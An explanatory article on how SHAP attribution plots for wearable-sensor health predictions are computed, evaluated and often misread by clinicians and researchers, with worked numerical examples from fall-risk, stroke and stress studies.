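# Attribution plots as an aid to clinicians reading predictions from wearable sensors

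## Predictions from wearable sensors and the explanations offered with them

Wearable sensors are small devices, such as smartwatches, adhesive patches and fingertip monitors, that record movement or bodily signals over minutes, days or longer. Machine-learning models use the recordings to predict whether the wearer is under stress, is likely to fall, or has heart failure that may soon get worse. Clinicians usually cannot see how a model reached its prediction, because it combines many measurements in ways that even its developers cannot follow by eye. To address this, researchers offer attribution plots, which are charts showing how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, either for one prediction or for many together. The most common way to compute them is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of methods that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among those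 who contributed to it.

### From a fingertip to a prediction

In *A Wearable Device Dataset for Mental Health Assessment Using Laser Doppler Flowmetry*, Nguyen, Le-Duc and colleagues (2025) cover most of the steps from sensor to clinician. They asked 132 adults aged 18 to 94 to lie still while devices on both middle fingertips shone light into the skin. One sensor measured blood flow in the smallest vessels from the way moving red cells scatter laser light. Another detected the faint glow of molecules that cells use in metabolism. Such devices produce a signal, which is a long series of readings over time. Participants did two sessions a day on five days across two weeks.

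For many models, researchers first condense the raw signal into features, which are single numbers such as mean heart rate or stride variability. Nguyen and colleagues split the blood-flow signal into five frequency bands, from slow swings that the vessel lining controls up to the heart's pulse, and measured how strong and how fast the oscillation was in each. They added facts about the person, including age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and heart rate.

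A record is the unit of data that receives its own prediction. In the fingertip study each session made one record, so a subject (the person the records come from) could have several. Researchers who work with long continuous signals often cut them into windows, short stretches that may last only seconds, and compute the features separately for each window. The model in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) sorts windows of skin-conductance, heart and movement signals into states such as mental effort, stress and exercise. Shim, Bishehsari and colleagues (2026), in *From wrist data to lifespan*, instead summarised seven days of wrist movement from each of 62,364 adults, so each subject has exactly one record, which covers a week. An explanation of one prediction may therefore concern a few seconds or a whole week of someone's life, and a clinician needs to know which in order to make much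 sense of the plot.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained several models to separate the records of people whose answers to a 21-item questionnaire fell in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress from everyone else's. The best model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random record from one group above a random record from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

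When the researchers split the records at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.99. A random split can put records from the same person on both sides, so a model can score well by picking up traits of individuals in the training data. When the researchers held out all the records of one person at a time, the AUC fell to 0.68. For grading the severity of symptoms, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.14. The lower figures are the better guide for a clinician with a new patient. Software will draw an attribution plot for a model with either score, and the reader cannot tell from the plot which score the model has.

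*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype for people with chronic heart failure that includes the steps after the model's prediction, which the fingertip study leaves out. A patch measures several values in the blood and sends them by phone to a server, where a model estimates the risk of decompensation, the point at which a failing heart can no longer keep up and the patient deteriorates. The cardiologist sees the risk as a percentage in an online portal. At 33% or below, the system recommends only routine checks. Above that, the cardiologist has to decide whether to intervene, and an explanation ought to help with that decision. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about the system before it was in use, and the explanations shown in the interviews were based on laboratory values.

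A local explanation covers a single record. For example, a study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses a force plot, a bar with coloured arrows showing which features push a prediction one way or the other, to attribute one participant's "At Risk" result to high stress readings, a raised average heart rate and a low step count. A group-level explanation, which much of the literature labels "global", pools the attributions of many records to show which features influence the model's predictions overall. Nguyen and colleagues and Shim and colleagues rank features in this way, and the ranking in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* is an average over every window in the test data. Developers can learn a good deal from such a ranking, but it is less useful to someone seeing a single patient, because the group's most important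 feature may have little effect on that patient's prediction.

### Four reasons for showing the plots to clinicians

Papers on wearables give four reasons for showing clinicians attribution plots: the plots show why the model made its prediction, let clinicians check the prediction against physiology, build trust, and suggest an action. These reasons tend to appear together, often in the same paragraph, but they are separate claims, and a plot could satisfy one without satisfying another.

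Showing why a model made a prediction is the most modest of these aims, and the fingertip study illustrates both its value and its limits. In the SHAP ranking for LightGBM, BMI, age, sex and heart rate ranked highest. None of these comes from the blood-flow and fluorescence signals that the device is designed to record, which is useful to know and would not have been clear from accuracy figures alone. But Nguyen and colleagues also trained LightGBM on the device's features alone, and when tested with one person held out at a time, it scored 0.70, against 0.68 with all features included. So the plot shows how one trained model uses its inputs, not how much information the sensor carries.

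One hope for attribution plots is that they let readers check a model against physiology. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* reports that its SHAP results "aligned with known autonomic, cardiovascular, and biomechanical responses". But such agreement can come from how the label was calculated. Shim and colleagues trained a model to identify people whose estimated biological age exceeded their real age, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. Their SHAP plots ranked a low amplitude of daily activity, meaning a small difference between active and restful hours, among the strongest signs of a higher biological age. This seems physiologically plausible, but the researchers had calculated biological age from the same wrist recordings, using a formula in which amplitude is one of three movement measures, so the plot largely reflects that formula.

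The fingertip study has a smaller problem of the same sort. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their SHAP plots that younger people are more likely to be stressed, and reported that ordinary statistical tests confirmed the patterns. But in those tests, questionnaire scores did not fall steadily with age. People aged 25 to 45 had the highest mean, 1.21, while the under-25s averaged 0.45, not far from the 0.33 of the over-45s.

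It is also unclear who can do the checking. In *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review models that infer activities such as walking from sensor data. Explanations in terms of single features, such as those from SHAP, help developers diagnose errors. For clinicians and caregivers who want to compare a model with what they know, Kundu and colleagues suggest explanations in terms of larger, meaningful units, such as the sub-activities that make up a complex activity.

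Nguyen and colleagues write that SHAP values can "foster trust and confidence in its use among healthcare professionals and researchers". Trust here means a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. The study measured the model's accuracy but not anyone's trust. More trust is also not always better. It is hard to say whether patients would benefit if the plots raised a clinician's confidence in a model with an AUC of 0.68 on new people.

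The same paper ends with the boldest claim, that the method yields "insights that can help clinicians tailor treatment plans and improve patient outcomes". Two of the model's top four features are age and sex, which no treatment plan can change. BMI can change, but the model learned only that BMI and questionnaire scores go together in these 132 people. A SHAP value has the same limit, because it gives only the feature's share in the prediction. Finding out whether a patient would feel less stressed after losing weight takes another kind of study.

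### How often anyone tests the claims

Researchers commonly sort tests of explanations by a scheme from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, set out its three levels:

- **Computational measures** ("functionally grounded" evaluation) involve no human judge. One such test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and looks for a sharp fall in accuracy. If accuracy barely moves, either the ranking was poor or other features carry the same information.
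- **Simplified tasks** ("human-grounded" evaluation) usually go to lay people, who might have to pick the most sensible of several explanations.
- **Real experts on real tasks** ("application-grounded" evaluation) means, in cardiology, cardiologists working on cardiac cases.

The levels suit different claims. Computation can partly establish whether a plot gives the model's actual reasons, but it cannot establish whether a nurse will notice an implausible prediction, whether a doctor will trust the model at the right times, or whether anyone will choose a better treatment. Those claims are about people, and for wearables these are mostly clinicians.

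Hardly any of the wearable studies have asked clinicians about the explanations. Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, searched seven databases and publishers for peer-reviewed health studies that explained a model's output on data from wearables, phones and similar sensors. They kept 25, all from 2018 to 2022. SHAP was the most popular method, used in 12 studies, and 22 of the 25 explained the model post hoc (after training and without changing it). Only five tested their explanations on users, three with healthy people and two with patients who had raised blood pressure. None of the five recruited clinicians, although many of the 25 studies intended their models for clinicians, for instance to detect opioid use or to track walking in multiple sclerosis.

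The five user studies differ so much that they hardly form a body of evidence. They range from a survey on step goals that took participants roughly four to six minutes to a six-month study that sent lifestyle advice by text message. They delivered their explanations mostly as written text, simple charts or app graphics. Abdelaal and colleagues also note that one of them, a 25-day trial of a stress app, had no control group, so nobody could separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation. Separating the two requires a prediction-only condition, in which some participants see the model's output without an explanation, so any study that claims a benefit for the plots themselves needs one.

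*Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment*, a 2026 review of models that estimate an older person's risk of falling, suggests that researchers' habits have changed little since the earlier review's search ended in 2022. Most of the studies it covers supplied an explanation without assessing it. Few checked whether the explanation stayed stable when the inputs shifted slightly or when the researchers trained the model on a different part of the data. Researchers who used post hoc methods, chiefly SHAP and feature-importance scores, usually applied them at group level, which leaves a clinician without an explanation of the individual patient's prediction.

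In a larger review of cardiac research, Salih and colleagues searched four databases up to August 2023 and found 213 studies that used some method of explanation, most often SHAP. Most of the studies used electrocardiograms, health records or scans rather than data from wearables. The largest group did not evaluate the explanations, and the next largest compared them with earlier publications. Another 27 used computational measures, and 23 (11%) drew on the judgement of clinicians or other medical experts. One of these 23 used photoplethysmography, the optical pulse measurement that many smartwatches also make.

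Even 11% is a high estimate, because Salih and colleagues counted any study in which experts assessed the explanation. Most of the 23 studies did not report how many experts took part or how experienced they were. In one of the better documented studies, 13 medical experts with an average of 16 years of experience reviewed SHAP explanations from a model that predicts the course of an inherited heart-muscle disease ten years ahead. Haas and colleagues define the third level more strictly. They had wanted to run an application-grounded study, but they did not claim the label because their 15 participants commented on a prototype instead of using it in their jobs. By that standard, at most 11% of the studies would reach the third level.

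The results of these evaluations are also suspiciously good. The explanation fully matched what the experts expected in 11 of the 23 expert studies and partly matched it in the other 12. Across all 213 papers, Salih and colleagues found only one whose explanation contradicted earlier findings. It seems more likely that the tests were easy to pass than that the explanations are really that sound. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers who compare a plot with the literature may pick the publications that agree with it.

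### What regulators ask

Regulators have addressed only part of this. In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). One criterion excludes software that analyses a signal from a sensor system, or a "pattern" of repeated measurements, so most models of the kind described above remain devices whatever explanation accompanies them. One of FDA's examples is software that monitors heart rate, perspiration and breathing from wearable products to detect a heart attack. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from a wearable's daily readings is also a device, because its output is specific and time-critical. A program that lists follow-up options for a patient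 with chronic lung disease from their age and average daily step count can avoid regulation as a device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. For this, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and its validation, along with notice of missing data. In another example, FDA faults a program because clinicians cannot learn which key variables influenced its recommendations. An attribution plot might supply that information, though FDA does not prescribe any particular kind of explanation. The European Union's AI Act imposes transparency and human-oversight duties on high-risk systems, which often include clinical software, as Haas and colleagues note. Users must be able to interpret the output correctly and intervene when necessary. These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into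 Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

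## How a force plot explains one record

A force plot has one arrow for each feature, above a horizontal axis of possible model outputs. Longer arrows mean larger attributions. Red arrows point right, towards higher outputs, and blue arrows point left. The two colours meet at the model's output for this record. The axis also marks the base value, the model's average output over a set of reference records. Prescience, a system that warned anaesthetists of low blood oxygen during surgery, used an early clinical display of this kind.

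The arrows come from a calculation that compares the patient with other people, and they are hard to read correctly without knowing how the comparison works.

### Dividing one prediction between two features

Suppose a model estimates an older person's risk of falling from two motion sensor features, stride variability (how much one step differs from the next) and walking speed. The model's average output is 0.20. For this person, the output is 0.40 when only stride variability is known, 0.30 when only walking speed is known, and 0.70 when both are known.

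The prediction is 0.50 above the base value, and the explanation has to divide that 0.50 between the features. An obvious way is to reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. The trouble is that the credit depends on the order:

| Order of revealing | Stride variability adds | Walking speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stride variability, then speed | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
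| Speed, then stride variability | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average of both orders | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages are the attributions. They add up to 0.50, the difference between the base value of 0.20 and the prediction of 0.70. A force plot of this record would have two red arrows that together stretch from 0.20 to 0.70.

This is the game-theory rule on which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. For any number of features, the rule is:

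$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- *φᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*.
- *F* is the set of all features, and |*F*| is how many there are.
- *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The sign Σ means that the calculation runs through every such group and adds up the results.
- *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. For the empty group, this is the base value.
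- The square bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group *S*.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

With two features, each of the two groups gets a weight of one half, as in the table. With three features, the empty group and the group of both other features get one third each, and the two single-feature groups get one sixth each. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares the features to a company's employees. Each employee's credit is the average rise in profit when they join whichever colleagues are already at work.

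Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that write a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties together. The base value and the numbers add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets zero. If a developer changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not fall. These are good reasons to divide the credit this way, but the proof takes the value function *v* as given, and most of the choices are in how to define *v*.

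The rule also hides interactions between features. In the fall example, stride variability alone adds 0.20 and walking speed alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. Shapley's rule splits the extra 0.20 equally between the two features, and an ordinary force plot has no separate arrow for it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents SHAP interaction values, which report such joint effects separately.

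Because of the joint effect, an arrow's length differs from the amount the output would fall without that feature. If walking speed became unknown again, the output would fall by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, but the arrow for walking speed is only 0.20 long.

### Filling in the features that are "unknown"

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide how to represent an unknown input. Statisticians have sometimes trained a separate model for every subset of features. With ten features that takes about a thousand models, and the result no longer describes the model the clinic uses.

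SHAP keeps the original model and fills in unknown features with values from reference data. To find the output with only stride variability known, the software combines this person's stride variability with each reference person's walking speed and averages the model's outputs. If five reference people give outputs of 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.65, the average is 0.40. The base value is the average output for the reference people, because the software takes every feature from them.

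The choice of reference therefore affects both where the arrows start and how long they are. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the record being explained. Against a reference in which both features are 0, each gets a credit of one half. Against a reference in which the first feature is already 1 and the second is 0, the second gets all the credit. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct because each explains the difference from its own reference.

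An all-zero reference is often not neutral, because the attributions can depend on how the developer codes the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses height, weight and sex. If the developer codes men as 0, a man's sex gets no attribution. If the developer codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to match, his sex gets −10, although the predictions have not changed. The problem is worse with wearables, since a heart rate of zero does not describe a typical wearer. Using many real records as the reference avoids most of these problems.

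The choice of whose records to use as the reference remains open. Chen and colleagues note that with older men as the reference, the plot explains why a particular older man's risk differs from that of other older men. A developer could also use the wearer's own earlier records, to show what is unusual for this person. In *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a tutorial that includes a model for recognising activities from phone sensors, Basu (2025) takes 20 examples from each of six activities, so that walking upstairs counts as much as sitting. This ensures that a small reference set includes every activity, but the base value is then an average over a mix of activities that doesn't match anyone's day.

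The choice of reference set can change which colour dominates the plot. Suppose a fall model's average output is 0.20 in the general population and about 0.50 in a reference set with equal numbers of people who fell and people who did not. A woman's output of 0.40 is twice the population average. In a plot that uses the balanced reference set, however, her blue arrows would outweigh her red ones, and a hurried reader might take her for a low-risk patient.

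The software can take walking speeds from all reference people or only from those whose stride variability resembles this person's. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively. They differ when features are correlated, as sensor features often are.

### Exact values for trees, estimates for other models

Shapley's formula needs the model's average output for every possible group of features. For 20 features there are about a million groups, and for 40 there are more than a trillion, so software needs a shortcut.

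The calculation can be exact for models made of decision trees. TreeExplainer, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, works through the branches of the trees instead of listing every group of features. By default, where a tree splits on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way, without borrowing values from reference records. If 30% of the training records went to a branch with an output of 0.6 and 70% to a branch with 0.1, the result is 0.25. An alternative setting treats the features as independent and borrows values from a reference set, as in the fall example.

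Both settings give the same arrows every time they are run on the same model and record. Chen and colleagues point out that the version with a reference set computes marginal Shapley values exactly, while the default only approximates the conditional ones. Which version a programmer gets can depend on whether they give the software a reference set along with the model, and a clinician could not tell from the plot which one was used.

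For other models, such as neural networks, developers often use Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of the groups. Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2023) used it in *QXAI* for a neural network that predicts heart rate from wrist and chest sensors. The software switches features on and off at random, records the model's output for each pattern, and fits a linear formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount, its attribution, when it is on. The fitting gives the most weight to patterns with nearly all features on or nearly all off, and the formula must match the base value and the prediction exactly.

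The fall example shows why this works. The formula has to start at 0.20 and end at 0.70. Turned on alone, stride variability adds 0.20 and walking speed adds 0.10, which leaves the total 0.20 short of 0.70. The best fit splits the shortfall equally, giving 0.30 for stride variability and 0.20 for walking speed, the same values as before.

Estimates based on only a sample of the patterns contain noise, so a second run can give somewhat different arrows. How fast the noise shrinks depends on the method and the number of features. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on three datasets. A version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but other methods did better with 280, probably because they used more of their samples on the features whose contributions varied most. This matters for wearables because developers can easily compute hundreds of features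 from a few sensors. Tree models avoid the problem and need considerably less computation. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain one kidney-disease dataset at low noise.

Kernel SHAP forces the arrows to reach the prediction even when their estimated lengths are noisy, so reaching it is no evidence that each arrow has the right length.

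Kernel SHAP grew out of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME also alters the record many times, notes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It gives more weight to altered versions that are close to the original record, because the simple model is meant to be accurate around this one case. The developer chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance.

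This choice changes the numbers. Suppose that in the fall example a pattern's weight halves for each feature switched off. The simple model then gives stride variability 0.33 and walking speed 0.23, starts from 0.11 instead of 0.20, and ends at 0.68 instead of 0.70. These numbers roughly describe how the model behaves near this person, but they don't divide up the difference between an average and the prediction, and even with the starting value they add up to slightly less than the prediction.

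Kundu and colleagues describe a study that applied LIME to a model for recognising activities from brain-wave recordings. In a record that the model correctly labelled as "working", fast gamma waves had the largest weights, up to 36%, while beta waves at the centre of the scalp counted against the label. LIME's percentages are not shares of the distance from the average patient, though someone used to force plots might read the 36% that way.

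### Reading the plots of two stroke patients

*Phase-specific multimodal biomarkers enable explainable assessment of upper limb dysfunction* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows force plots for two people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. Each patient sat at a table, touched a marker, brought the hand to the lips, touched the marker again and returned to the start. Motion sensors on the breastbone, upper arm and wrist recorded the movement, and electrodes recorded the activity of seven muscles. The researchers fed the signals into a computer model of the arm to estimate forces, and computed features separately for the four phases of the movement. They averaged three repetitions to get one record per patient.

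The prediction model estimates the patient's score on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment for the upper limb, a clinical test of arm function with a maximum of 66. Li and colleagues trained it on 47 patients and tested it on 18 others.

The plots are easiest to read if you start from the base value, about 24.2 points, which is the average predicted score in the training data. The first patient's predicted score is 27.26, about 3.1 points higher, so the red arrows must add that much more than the blue ones subtract.

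Three features stand out among those that pushed the score up. Two measure co-contraction (how strongly opposing muscles work against each other) between the front and back of the shoulder muscle, one as the hand moves to the mouth and the other as it returns to the start. The third is the smoothness of the turning force at the elbow as the hand moves to the mouth. The only sizeable blue arrow is for the same shoulder co-contraction measure in the remaining phase with the arm raised, when the hand goes back to the marker.

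The second patient's predicted score is 20.52, about 3.7 points below the base value, because the blue arrows outweigh the red ones. The main blue arrows represent the coordination of elbow and shoulder on the way to the mouth, the work of the triceps during the first reach, and the smoothness of the triceps force on the way to the mouth. Two red arrows, for work at the elbow as the hand returns to the marker and for triceps work in the final phase, partly offset them.

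These arrows can be explained more fully than usual because the model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Chen and colleagues show that for such a model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. If the prediction rises by 1.2 points for each standard deviation of elbow smoothness and a patient is half a standard deviation below average, the arrow is 0.6 points long and blue.

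This formula helps explain why shoulder co-contraction raised the first patient's score in two phases and lowered it in another. Either the patient's co-contraction was above average in some phases and below average in others, or the model's coefficients for it have opposite signs in different phases. The arrows fit both explanations, so a clinician would need the patient's values and the coefficients to tell them apart.

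Across the whole group, the most important feature was how far the trunk moved as the hand went to the mouth, since patients with a weak arm often lean forward to compensate. Yet Li and colleagues don't name it as a main driver for either patient. In a linear model, trunk movement contributes little to a patient's prediction whenever it is close to average, even if its coefficient is large.

The formula also weakens one of Li and colleagues' reasons for using SHAP, which is that correlated features can make the ranking of coefficients unreliable and SHAP is more robust. If each arrow is a coefficient times a distance from the average, an unreliable coefficient gives an unreliable arrow.

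Researchers can misread force plots too. Shaik and colleagues show one for a 25-year-old man on his lunch break, with a predicted heart rate of 71.24 beats per minute and a base value of 72.95. They write that red features contribute negatively and push the prediction higher, and that blue features contribute positively and push it lower. This is contradictory because a positive SHAP value raises the output. They also describe two features as raising the heart rate to the expected value of 72.95, but the explanation starts at that value, and the arrows lead from there down to 71.24.

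A waterfall plot makes that mistake less likely. It shows the same attributions in rows, with the base value at the bottom and the prediction at the top. Each row moves the total right or left, and the patient's value appears in grey beside the feature's name, according to the page on SHAP's *waterfall plot*. A reader can follow the sum one step at a time, which is harder in a force plot because its arrows are packed into a single bar.

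The plots also treat small contributions differently. SHAP sorts the rows of a waterfall plot by size and, once there are more than ten, merges the smallest into a single row. In a force plot, SHAP labels only features whose attributions exceed an adjustable threshold, so a few centimetres of the bar can consist of thin, unlabelled arrows. With dozens of sensor features, these small contributions may add up to more than the contribution of any labelled feature.

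### Arrows in log-odds

The arrows for the stroke patients are in points on a clinical scale, which makes them fairly easy to interpret. For models that predict whether an event will happen, such as a fall or a hospital admission, the arrows are often in log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A log-odds of 0 means a risk of 50%, and negative values mean lower risks. SHAP uses this scale by default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a tree-based method, because the trees' outputs add up in log-odds and not in probabilities.

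On this scale, arrows of equal length can represent different changes in risk. Suppose a feature adds 1.5. If the other features have brought the total to −5, the risk rises from 0.7% to 2.9%, an increase of about two percentage points. If they have brought it to −0.5, the same arrow raises the risk from 38% to 73%, an increase of 35 points. In both cases the odds become about 4.5 times as high. In Haas and colleagues' heart-failure prototype, which had a threshold of 33%, the first change would not have changed the advice.

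An arrow therefore has no fixed value in percentage points. Its effect on the risk depends on where it starts in the bar, which depends on the order in which the software stacks the arrows.

An option in SHAP relabels the axis of a force plot with probabilities. This makes the final prediction easier to read, but the arrows keep their log-odds lengths, so the percentages are unevenly spaced. The relabelled base value can also mislead clinicians who take it for the average risk of the reference group. If that group were two people with risks of 1% and 50%, their average risk would be about 25%. Their log-odds are −4.6 and 0, which average −2.3, so the axis would show a base value of about 9%.

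### What a reader cannot learn from the arrows

A force plot has no error bars and does not show when a prediction is wrong. The stroke model was off by 0.95 points on average in the 18 test patients, about a third of the distance that the first patient's arrows cover. The heart-rate model's average error was 3.33 beats per minute, but the arrows in the lunch-break plot explain a difference of only 1.71 beats from the base value, which is well within that error.

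The arrows are uncertain too, because a model trained on other patients would have learned something slightly different. SHAP's page on waterfall plots gives an example from a model that predicts whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. One person's capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowered the predicted probability. A plot of many people shows that small gains lowered it more than having no gains did. The page does not explain why, and recommends training the model repeatedly on resampled data to find out how uncertain such results are. The same check would be useful for a model trained on 47 stroke patients, to see whether the same arrows appear each time.

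The arrows in a force plot are easy to misread as a list of things to change. Li and colleagues do this when they attribute one patient's low predicted score mainly to poor coordination and jerky muscle force, "suggesting rehabilitation should focus on coordination training and motor control". That may be good advice, but the plot is not evidence for it. The model learned that patients with better coordination tend to have higher arm scores. A smaller stroke could cause both, in which case a patient could practise until the coordination measure improved and the arm would still be about as weak. The study could not test whether training helps, because nobody in it received any.

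Chen and colleagues explain that SHAP values can describe what happens when someone changes a model's inputs, which is different from changing the things those inputs measure. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing attribution with cause is a major source of misreadings when the stakes are high.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how far SHAP values can diverge from causal effects in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a software company, so they knew exactly what caused people to renew a subscription. When they trained a model on the data, its SHAP values linked reporting more bugs to a higher chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect, and running into bugs made renewal less likely. The link appeared because people who needed the product used it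 more, reported more bugs and renewed anyway, and the model had no measure of how much they needed it.

The SHAP values for discounts were misleading in the opposite direction. Discounts slightly increased renewals in the simulation, but their SHAP values made them appear to reduce renewals, because sales staff gave the largest discounts to the customers most likely to leave. The same error can occur in medicine. Clinicians give walking frames to people who are likely to fall, so a model that predicts falls may well give the frame a red arrow, but that isn't a reason to remove the frame.

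The SHAP values did match the true effect for one feature, the state of the economy, which was unrelated to the other measured features and to any hidden cause. Few measurements from a patient's body are that independent. Dillon and colleagues recommend experiments or statistical methods that adjust for common causes, but those methods work only if somebody has measured the causes.

Li and colleagues also suggest using trunk movement as a live signal to alert patients when they lean forward during training. To test this sensible idea, researchers would have to give the signal to some patients but not others and compare their arm scores afterwards.

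## How explanations are summarised for one person and for a group

A force plot explains one record. Part of *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* uses 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. At that rate, one day of wear yields 5,760 predictions, too many for anyone to read a force plot for each. Researchers therefore summarise the attributions across one person's records, across people, or across all records at once. How they do this can change which feature ranks highest, and even whether it seems to raise or lower the prediction.

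### One number for many attributions

The simplest summary is the signed mean, the average of a feature's attributions. Suppose skin conductance gets attributions of +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 in four of one person's windows. The signed mean is 0, which looks as if skin conductance had no effect, although it moved all four predictions.

To avoid this, researchers usually drop the minus signs before averaging, which gives the mean absolute value, here 0.3. But a feature that adds 0.3 in every window and one that subtracts 0.3 in every window also have a mean absolute value of 0.3. *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (2026), a study of how frail people walk, notes that the averages in its bar charts show how strongly a feature influenced the model but not in which direction. It also warns against comparing the sizes of attributions between models, because each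 model has its own output scale.

One advantage of signed means is that they add up, like the arrows for a single record. Their sum is the difference between the base value and the person's average prediction, so a clinician could read them as a force plot for a whole week. Mean absolute values don't add up to anything in particular. For a group, though, signed means can be useless. If the model is linear and the group serves as its own reference, every feature has a signed mean of exactly zero, because people above the average cancel out people below it.

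It is best to look at both importance and direction, as a study of smartwatch data shows. In *AdaptStress*, Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the stress score that Garmin derives from heart rate and its variability, using data from 16 adults who wore a Garmin watch for 10 to 15 weeks. REM sleep had an importance of 0.52 and a direction of −0.15 for participant 8, but 0.85 and +0.02 for participant 15. Wang and colleagues call this "a complete inversion of the typical pattern".

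That seems too strong. If the direction is a signed mean on the same scale as the importance, then REM sleep raised participant 15's forecasts by 0.435 on average and lowered them by 0.415. The effect was large, but almost equal in both directions. Even for participant 8, about a third of the total effect was upwards.

### Beeswarm plots and rankings by class

A beeswarm plot shows individual attributions, with a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each record. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value, usually red for high and blue for low. The software stacks dots that would overlap, so a row is thicker where many records have similar attributions. The features with the largest mean absolute attributions are normally at the top.

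*Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia* (2025) gives a typical example. Its model uses sensor data to predict whether a person with dementia will soon become agitated, and the plot shows the top 24 features. The first row is for how much movement in the hallway varies. Red dots lie mostly on the right, so highly variable hallway movement pushed the predictions towards agitation. If red and blue dots were mixed on both sides, the effect would depend on other features or differ from person to person.

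A beeswarm plot preserves the signs of the attributions, which a bar chart loses, but it doesn't show which person each dot comes from. A thousand dots may come from a thousand people or from one, and a distant cluster of ten dots may represent ten unusual patients or one patient on ten occasions.

When a model chooses between several states, each feature gets a separate attribution for each state. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* found that raised skin conductance and heart rate drove predictions of stress, while highly variable movement drove predictions of anaerobic exercise. If a model's outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so a feature's attributions across the classes add up to zero. With two classes, the attributions are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, and the features rank the same for both. With three or more, a feature can rank near the top for one class and near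 the bottom for another. A single ranking over all classes hides this, so a reader who wants to know which features drive predictions of stress needs the ranking for stress.

### People with more records

People who wear a device for longer contribute more records. Suppose heart rate gets an attribution of 0.10 in each of person A's 90 records and 0.50 in each of person B's 10 records. If a researcher pools all 100 records, the mean attribution is 0.14. Averaging within each person first, and then across the two people, gives 0.30.

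Features can rank differently depending on whether all records are pooled or each person counts equally. Suppose step count has an attribution of 0.20 in every record of both people. It then ranks above heart rate in the pooled data, where heart rate averages 0.14, but below it when each person counts equally, where heart rate averages 0.30.

*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* averaged explanations over all test windows, which gives more weight to people who contributed more of them. This average describes the typical window, which might suit an engineer who wants to know what the model does all day. Clinicians treat people, so averaging by person is usually the better choice for them. The unequal weighting is a more serious problem if wearing time is related to health, for example if patients take the device off on bad days.

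Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, applies the same rule to predictions. Each person's window-level predictions are averaged into one score before performance is measured, so that people with more windows don't count for more. On wrist-movement data from 55 people, 23 of whom had depression, the AUC was 0.830 with all windows pooled and 0.928 with one score per person. Averaging can worsen a result, but it can also improve one, because the noise in single windows partly cancels out.

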